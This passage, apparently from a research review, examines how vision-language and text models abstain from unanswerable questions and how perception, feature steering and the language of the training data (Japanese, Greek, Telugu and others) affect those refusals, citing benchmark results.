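To find the relevant features in LLaVA-1.6, Hasanov and colleagues built multiple-choice questions from GQA, an ordinary image benchmark, and included "Unanswerable" as an option. The 20,000 unanswerable examples had the wrong image, an absent object, a false premise or no correct option. The researchers kept the cases where the model had chosen correctly and looked for features that were more active when it abstained, and for others that were more active when it answered. They then strengthened three abstention features and suppressed three answering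 features while the model processed the prompt. A gate made the change stronger when the abstention features were already active.

One feature separated abstentions from answers in these examples with an AUROC of 0.998. But in all of them the model was about to choose either "Unanswerable" or a correct answer, so the feature may simply reflect that choice.

The test on UNK-VQA, which was not part of the search for features, is more informative.

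| Method | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions rejected | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Rejecting answers the model doubts when asked | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Steering without sparse features | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

Dr. No gained 17 points on unanswerable questions and lost 6 on answerable ones. Replacing the selected features with random ones gave a harmonic mean of 35.6%, almost the same as making no change, so the choice of features mattered. The sparse autoencoder may not have mattered much, because steering with the ordinary hidden state did nearly as well.

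The benefit also varied with the reason a question was unanswerable. On MM-UPD's wrong-image questions, Dr. No raised dual accuracy (the share of question pairs in which the model got both questions right) from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best result of any method tested. When the correct option was missing, Dr. No reached only 30.2%, compared with 41.3% for a method that rejected answers the model gave a low probability. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no universal direction governs abstention, which is consistent with the VAD-R probe's poor transfer.

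They also searched for features in Qwen3.5-2B using the unanswerable maths problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Steering with these features improved abstention on other maths problems, but not on questions that require combining facts from several texts. On UNK-VQA's images, steering raised the same model's rejection of unanswerable questions from 12.6% to 50.9%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 43.4% to 32.4%. The paper lists only the maths problems as a source of features for Qwen, but doesn't state that the image test used those features. If it did, text and images would share part of the signal for abstention.

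### How much perception explains

On VAD-R, poor perception can't explain most of the failures of models such as GPT-5.4-mini, which recognised 89% of the unanswerable questions when asked whether they could be answered, but otherwise declined only 12% of them. In Qwen2.5-VL, the probes detected much of the relevant information even when the model answered directly.

However, VAD-R probably understates perception problems. Qwen3.6-27B rejected more than three-quarters of the unanswerable candidates it checked. Many of these were probably answerable, but some may have lacked evidence in ways the model couldn't detect. Because the benchmark is built from problems that one VLM can detect, it will contain fewer of the problems that VLMs in general miss.

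Perception seems to matter for counting, even on the approved questions. When asked explicitly whether a question could be answered, Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognised every unanswerable question about text or location but only 43% of those about counting. It may not have detected that some of the objects were hidden or too small to count. When asked to answer directly, it declined none of the 63 unanswerable counting questions.

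Probing the model at several points could help locate such failures. Suppose researchers photographed a shelf of jars twice, once with every jar visible and once with some hidden behind a box, and asked how many jars there were. If no probe could distinguish the two cases from the image encoder's output, the encoder would be the likely source of the problem. If a probe could distinguish them there but not in the language model's later layers, the information would have been lost between the two. If probes could distinguish them at every point but the model still gave a number for the partly hidden shelf, sharper images would be unlikely to help.

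## Whether the language of the training data explains the failures

A model that declines an English question about a blurred label may still invent an answer when asked the same question in Japanese. It may have seen too little Japanese to read Japanese text or follow the question. It may have seen plenty of Japanese but no Japanese examples of declining. Or it may have learned to decline in English without carrying that over to Japanese.

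A shortage of Japanese refusals matters much less if refusals in other languages transfer. The idealised formula for the share of negative samples can be used to estimate roughly how much less. Suppose a training set has 10,000 English examples, including 1,500 refusals, and 10,000 Japanese examples, including 50 refusals. For a model that ignores the language, refusals make up 7.75% of the data. If it detects a smudge that is 20 times as likely when a question is unanswerable as when it is answerable, it abstains 63% of the time in both languages. Given the same smudge, a model that learns each language separately abstains 78% of the time in English and 9% in Japanese.

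### Two models that refused less often in JDocQA

Onami and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains why two of their models used JDocQA's refusal sentence less than the rest. OpenCALM-7B gave it for 11.9% of questions and weblab-10B for 13.7%, compared with about 20% or more for the others.

A lack of Japanese training data is a poor explanation for the failures. OpenCALM and weblab are Japanese models, but so are the rinna, PLaMo and StableLM models that refused more often. Llama-2-7B was the only one of the nine language models not built for Japanese, so a shortage of Japanese data should have affected it most. Yet it correctly refused 25 of the 59 unanswerable short-answer questions, compared with 16 for OpenCALM and 15 for weblab.

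Llama-2's tokenizer may also have contributed to its refusals. Most of the models could take in only 1,024 tokens, and the documents' text averages about 1,000 characters. A tokenizer designed mainly for English splits Japanese into more tokens, so Llama-2 may have received less of each document.

OpenCALM and weblab were not clearly worse at judging which questions to refuse. Their refusal rates were closer to the true share of unanswerable questions. OpenCALM correctly refused 16 of the 59 questions, compared with about 7 if it had refused at random at its overall rate. The two smallest rinna models refused more often but correctly refused only 14 and 13, compared with about 12 for random refusals at a 20% rate. These comparisons are rough because the overall rates include open-ended questions.

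The failures may also have causes other than pretraining. Onami and colleagues searched for the best training settings, which may have differed between models. OpenCALM and weblab had the lowest average test scores of the nine models, so they may have learned less from fine-tuning in general, including when to use the refusal sentence.

### What Japanese training data changed

A more direct test is to train copies of the same model on data in different languages. *Jagle* (Sugiura, Sasagawa and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset of 9.2 million Japanese examples with images. It compared this dataset with FineVision, an English dataset of 24 million examples, by training copies of a 2.2-billion-parameter model on each dataset and on both together. All copies started from the same language model and image encoder and trained for the same number of steps.

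| Training data | Average on 10 Japanese benchmarks | Average on 10 English benchmarks | Revised JDocQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineVision | 29.6 | 57.7 | 15.5 |
| Jagle | 51.3 | 52.3 | 60.8 |
| Both | 50.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

Language-specific data clearly affects competence, but the gains were uneven. On a benchmark about Japanese text in photographs, such as road signs, the score rose from 18.2 with FineVision to 55.2 with Jagle. On CVQA-JA, which has multiple-choice questions about Japanese culture, it rose only from 45.0 to 46.0. The copy trained on English images could therefore understand some Japanese, presumably because its language model already did. It seems to have lacked practice at reading Japanese in images, and perhaps at giving short Japanese answers.

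That could affect abstention indirectly, since a model has to read a page to tell that the answer isn't on it. But the Jagle experiment didn't measure abstention, and a model that reads better won't necessarily decline more often.

Much of Jagle also seems to contain few examples of declining to answer. Qwen3-VL wrote most of the questions and answers. Its four public prompts, which cover subsets that make up about 30% of the examples, all require questions that a person could answer correctly from the image and general knowledge, without guesses or opinions. Two of them, for charts and documents, also require it to return nothing if the image quality is poor, so an illegible chart that could have become an example of abstention would have been left out. Other parts of Jagle may still contain refusals.

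The rise on JDocQA from 15.5 to 60.8 doesn't settle whether the language of the training data explains the failures, because the test was a revised version. For *JAMMEval*, Sugiura, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had people review seven Japanese benchmarks and rewrite or remove faulty questions, so that each would have one clear answer that depended on the image. For JDocQA, they removed 26% of the questions and kept 861, all in a short-answer format. Ten models averaged 42.5% accuracy on the original questions and 68.8% on the revised ones.

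*JAMMEval* doesn't specify whether the revised JDocQA kept the unanswerable questions. Some could have remained, since "not mentioned in the text" is a clear answer. But the annotators also dropped questions whose images contained too little information, and the prompt asked only for an accurate and concise answer. When a question came with several images, they kept only the first, which could have made answerable questions unanswerable unless someone rewrote them. A model's score on the revised JDocQA therefore isn't evidence of how often it abstains.

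### Missing answers in Kaleidoscope

Models can fail to answer more often in languages with less training data, which is the opposite of what the simplest explanation predicts. Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues (2025) collected 20,911 multiple-choice exam questions in 18 languages for *Kaleidoscope*. Pangea-7B, an open model trained on data in 39 languages, gave no valid answer to 452 of the 1,000 Telugu questions, as well as 160 questions in Persian, 130 in Hindi and 125 in Serbian.

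The format error rate, which measures these failures, counts refusals together with replies that name no option or an invalid one, so a failure isn't necessarily an abstention. The prompt also required Pangea to put its choice in a specific field of a structured reply, and this instruction was in English whatever the language of the question. Since the exam questions were meant to be answerable, refusing one would usually have been a mistake.

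Salazar and colleagues suggest several causes, including too little training data in the language, how the model splits unfamiliar scripts into tokens, and poor alignment between images and text. Their results suggest that the cause involves the images. Pangea's average format error rate across languages was 13.5% on questions with images and 0.03% on questions without them. It therefore followed the format almost perfectly in Persian, Hindi and Serbian when there was no image. The same comparison isn't possible for Telugu because all the Telugu questions had images.

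Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also left many English questions unanswered, mainly ones about health, but Salazar and colleagues attribute this to the companies' content policies. If so, these were safety refusals, and counting every missing answer as an abstention would overstate how careful the models were about evidence in English.

But a format error can be a real abstention. When the researchers replaced the images with random ones, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's format error rate rose from 0.04% to 3.12%. In several cases, the model had pointed out that the image didn't match the question, which was the right response but was counted as a failure. The model still chose an option for nearly 97% of the questions with random images.

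### Rare refusals in medical answers

Refusal can vary little by language, as tests on medical questions without images show. *HealMed* (2026) tested models in nine languages on questions whose translations had been checked by physicians and other medical experts. For open-ended questions, it counted a refusal only when the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information.

GPT-4o refused none of the 400 questions in English, 6 (1.5%) in Swahili and 8 (2.0%) in Zulu. The other three models in this comparison, GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, refused at most 0.06% of the questions across all languages. *HealMed* notes that differences in company policy may explain some of the variation. These refusals may also have been unrelated to missing evidence.

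The quality of answers varied much more. Across a separate group of ten models, 10.3% of the English responses scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Most of the models with large declines were open ones whose refusals the study didn't count, so these results don't show whether models become more cautious in the languages where their answers get worse. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash appear in both groups, and their average quality was about the same in lower-resource languages (those with less digital text and labelled data) as in the others.

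Translation can also distort such comparisons. When experts corrected the machine translations of HealMed's multiple-choice and classification questions, models' measured accuracy rose or fell by an average of 4.9 percentage points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. In a test of abstention, a bad translation could remove the information needed to answer, and the scoring would then penalise a model for correctly declining.

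### Very short refusals in Japanese

A Japanese safety test better indicates that the composition of the training data can affect how a model refuses. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) used questions that are harmful only when combined with an image. One example pairs a picture of a banknote with a message announcing a plan to print a million copies.

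People rated the responses from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 mean unsafe, 3 means safe but uninformative or seriously flawed, and 4 and 5 mean safe and useful. Each model received 80 prompts with images in each language, but a content filter blocked some of GPT-5's responses.

| Model | Safe and useful, English | Safe and useful, Japanese | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | 85.0% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
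| GPT-5 | 96.1% | 85.7% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| InternVL3 | 71.2% | 28.8% | 11.2% | 23.8% |
| LLM-JP-4-VL | 46.2% | 5.0% | 18.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96.2% | 47.5% | 3.8% | 10.0% |

The comparison between languages is preliminary because one of the researchers rated the English responses alone, while two native speakers rated the Japanese responses and a third person settled disagreements. Still, the drops for the three open models are too large to attribute easily to a slightly generous rater.

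LLM-JP-4-VL gave unsafe responses less often in Japanese, but it almost never gave a useful one, because many of its replies were extremely short. Asked in Japanese whether to jump in front of the train in a picture, it replied only "Impossible". When the question named the train and had no picture, it explained the danger. Noe and colleagues found the very short replies only in Japanese.

Weak Japanese is unlikely to be the reason. The 9-billion-parameter model of that name, trained on Jagle and FineVision, averaged 70.8 on the ten Japanese benchmarks, about the same as Qwen3-VL-8B. The short answers in Jagle may be a better explanation. They average about 60 tokens, compared with 115 in FineVision, and the average falls to about 36 without one subset of long page descriptions. A model could learn from this data to reply briefly to Japanese questions about images, but nobody has tested this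 by retraining the model with longer answers.

All of these are safety refusals, so the results don't show whether LLM-JP-4-VL would decline to read a blurred label. Noe and colleagues often had to infer that the model had recognised the object, because a bare "no" doesn't show what it saw in the image. If the model gave equally short replies to unanswerable questions, researchers would struggle to tell an abstention from a safety refusal or an ordinary negative answer.

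### Abstention across languages in text models

Studies of text models deal with abstention more directly. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of getting a model to abstain when it would otherwise answer wrongly. As with InBoL, the questions may have answers that the model doesn't know. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) describes Feng and Shi's work as the first study of multilingual abstention.

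Existing abstention methods worked less well in languages with little training data, such as Tamil and Nepali. With the open model Aya-13B, their scores fell by 8.4% on average. In one method, the model rates its confidence and abstains when the rating is low. This method's score on translated exam questions fell from 61.3% in high-resource languages to 48.6% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, Aya gave almost every question the same confidence rating, such as 0.8, so the rating no longer separated good answers from bad ones.

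The score makes other results harder to interpret. It counts a decision as correct if the model answers correctly or abstains when its answer would have been wrong, so a model that never abstains gets a score equal to its accuracy. If such a model answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 45% in Tamil, its score falls by 35 points although its willingness to abstain hasn't changed. The scores of a method based on instruction tuning fell by 35.3% on average, but that alone doesn't show that abstention learned in training failed to transfer.

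Feng and colleagues also developed a method in which the model criticises its proposed answer in three languages related to that of the question before deciding whether to abstain. It improved scores in low-resource languages by up to 9.2% over the best alternative. Its most common error was answering wrongly in high-resource languages and abstaining unnecessarily in low-resource ones, so less training data in a language did not make the model too willing to answer. *MKA* (2025) also uses several languages at answer time, treating agreement between them as a guide to whether a text model should abstain.

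### A shared signal and a shifting threshold

The study closest to the question of missing evidence uses maths problems. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) translated 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants from English into French and Greek. The variants leave out or contradict information needed for the solution. The researchers asked models to solve each problem step by step, and in a second prompt also allowed them to call it unsolvable.

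The researchers trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether a problem was solvable. Probes trained on all the languages together were never significantly worse than those trained on one language, and were often better. This suggests that the models represent solvability similarly in each language, so learning about missing conditions in English could in principle help in Greek. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the combined probes also had more training examples. Training a probe only on English and testing it on Greek would be a stricter test.

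The models' written answers varied more by language. When the prompt allowed "unsolvable" as an answer, Llama-3.1-8B recognised far more unsolvable problems in English than in French or Greek. Two other versions of Llama, one adapted to French and one to Greek, each abstained most in the language it was adapted to, but their false refusals in that language also rose sharply. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues conclude that adaptation lowered the threshold for abstaining.

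The table shows how many solvable problems the models solved under the ordinary prompt. For each prompt, it also shows the share of unsolvable problems on which the model's written verdict agreed with the probe's prediction.

| Model and language | Solvable problems solved | Agreement, ordinary prompt | Agreement, "unsolvable" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 23.3% | 40.0% | 51.0% |
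| Llama-3.1-8B, French | 15.0% | 37.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greek | 14.4% | 30.5% | 52.3% |
| French version, English | 7.7% | 33.0% | 43.4% |
| French version, French | 7.4% | 30.8% | 55.8% |
| Greek version, English | 17.6% | 37.5% | 41.3% |
| Greek version, Greek | 14.7% | 27.3% | 55.6% |

Adaptation to Greek barely changed how many Greek problems the model could solve, and the French version solved only half as many French problems as Llama-3.1-8B. So better mathematics in those languages doesn't explain why the adapted models abstained more often. The study doesn't separate the effect of more French or Greek text from the effect of any refusals in the adaptation data.

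The prompt also tended to matter more outside English. For five of the six models tested, allowing "unsolvable" as an answer increased agreement least in English. The exception, Qwen3-4B, gained slightly less in French than in English. Some apparent failures to transfer may therefore occur because the prompt doesn't mention an option that the model would use if offered.

Models also do not always abstain less in languages in which they perform worse. Under the ordinary prompt, two Qwen3 models solved fewer of the solvable problems in Greek than in English, but they recognised more unsolvable problems and made fewer false refusals.

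### Varying language and refusals together

No published study appears to have varied both the language of the training data and the number of negative samples, for either text models or VLMs. Researchers could do this by fine-tuning four copies of the same VLM on the same images, with equal numbers of English and Japanese questions. One copy's training data would include no examples of declining to answer, while the other three would have them only in English, only in Japanese, or in both languages. Researchers would then test each copy in both languages on matched answerable and unanswerable questions.

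If abstention transfers between languages, the copy trained on English refusals should also decline more unanswerable Japanese questions, without many more false refusals. If that copy improves only in English while the copy trained on Japanese refusals improves in Japanese, the missing Japanese examples matter. If neither copy improves in Japanese, the model may not be able to read the Japanese in the images. A separate test on legible, answerable Japanese questions would help check this.

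The scoring would have to accept refusals in any wording, in English or Japanese. A copy trained to decline in English might refuse a Japanese question in English, and a search for Japanese phrases would miss that refusal. It would also help to ask each copy directly what the image lacks. *VLURes* (Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues, 2025) includes a related task in English, Japanese, Swahili and Urdu, in which models identify the parts of an article that its picture doesn't show. If a copy could name the missing evidence in Japanese but still invented an answer to an ordinary Japanese question, its problem would be with declining rather than with Japanese.
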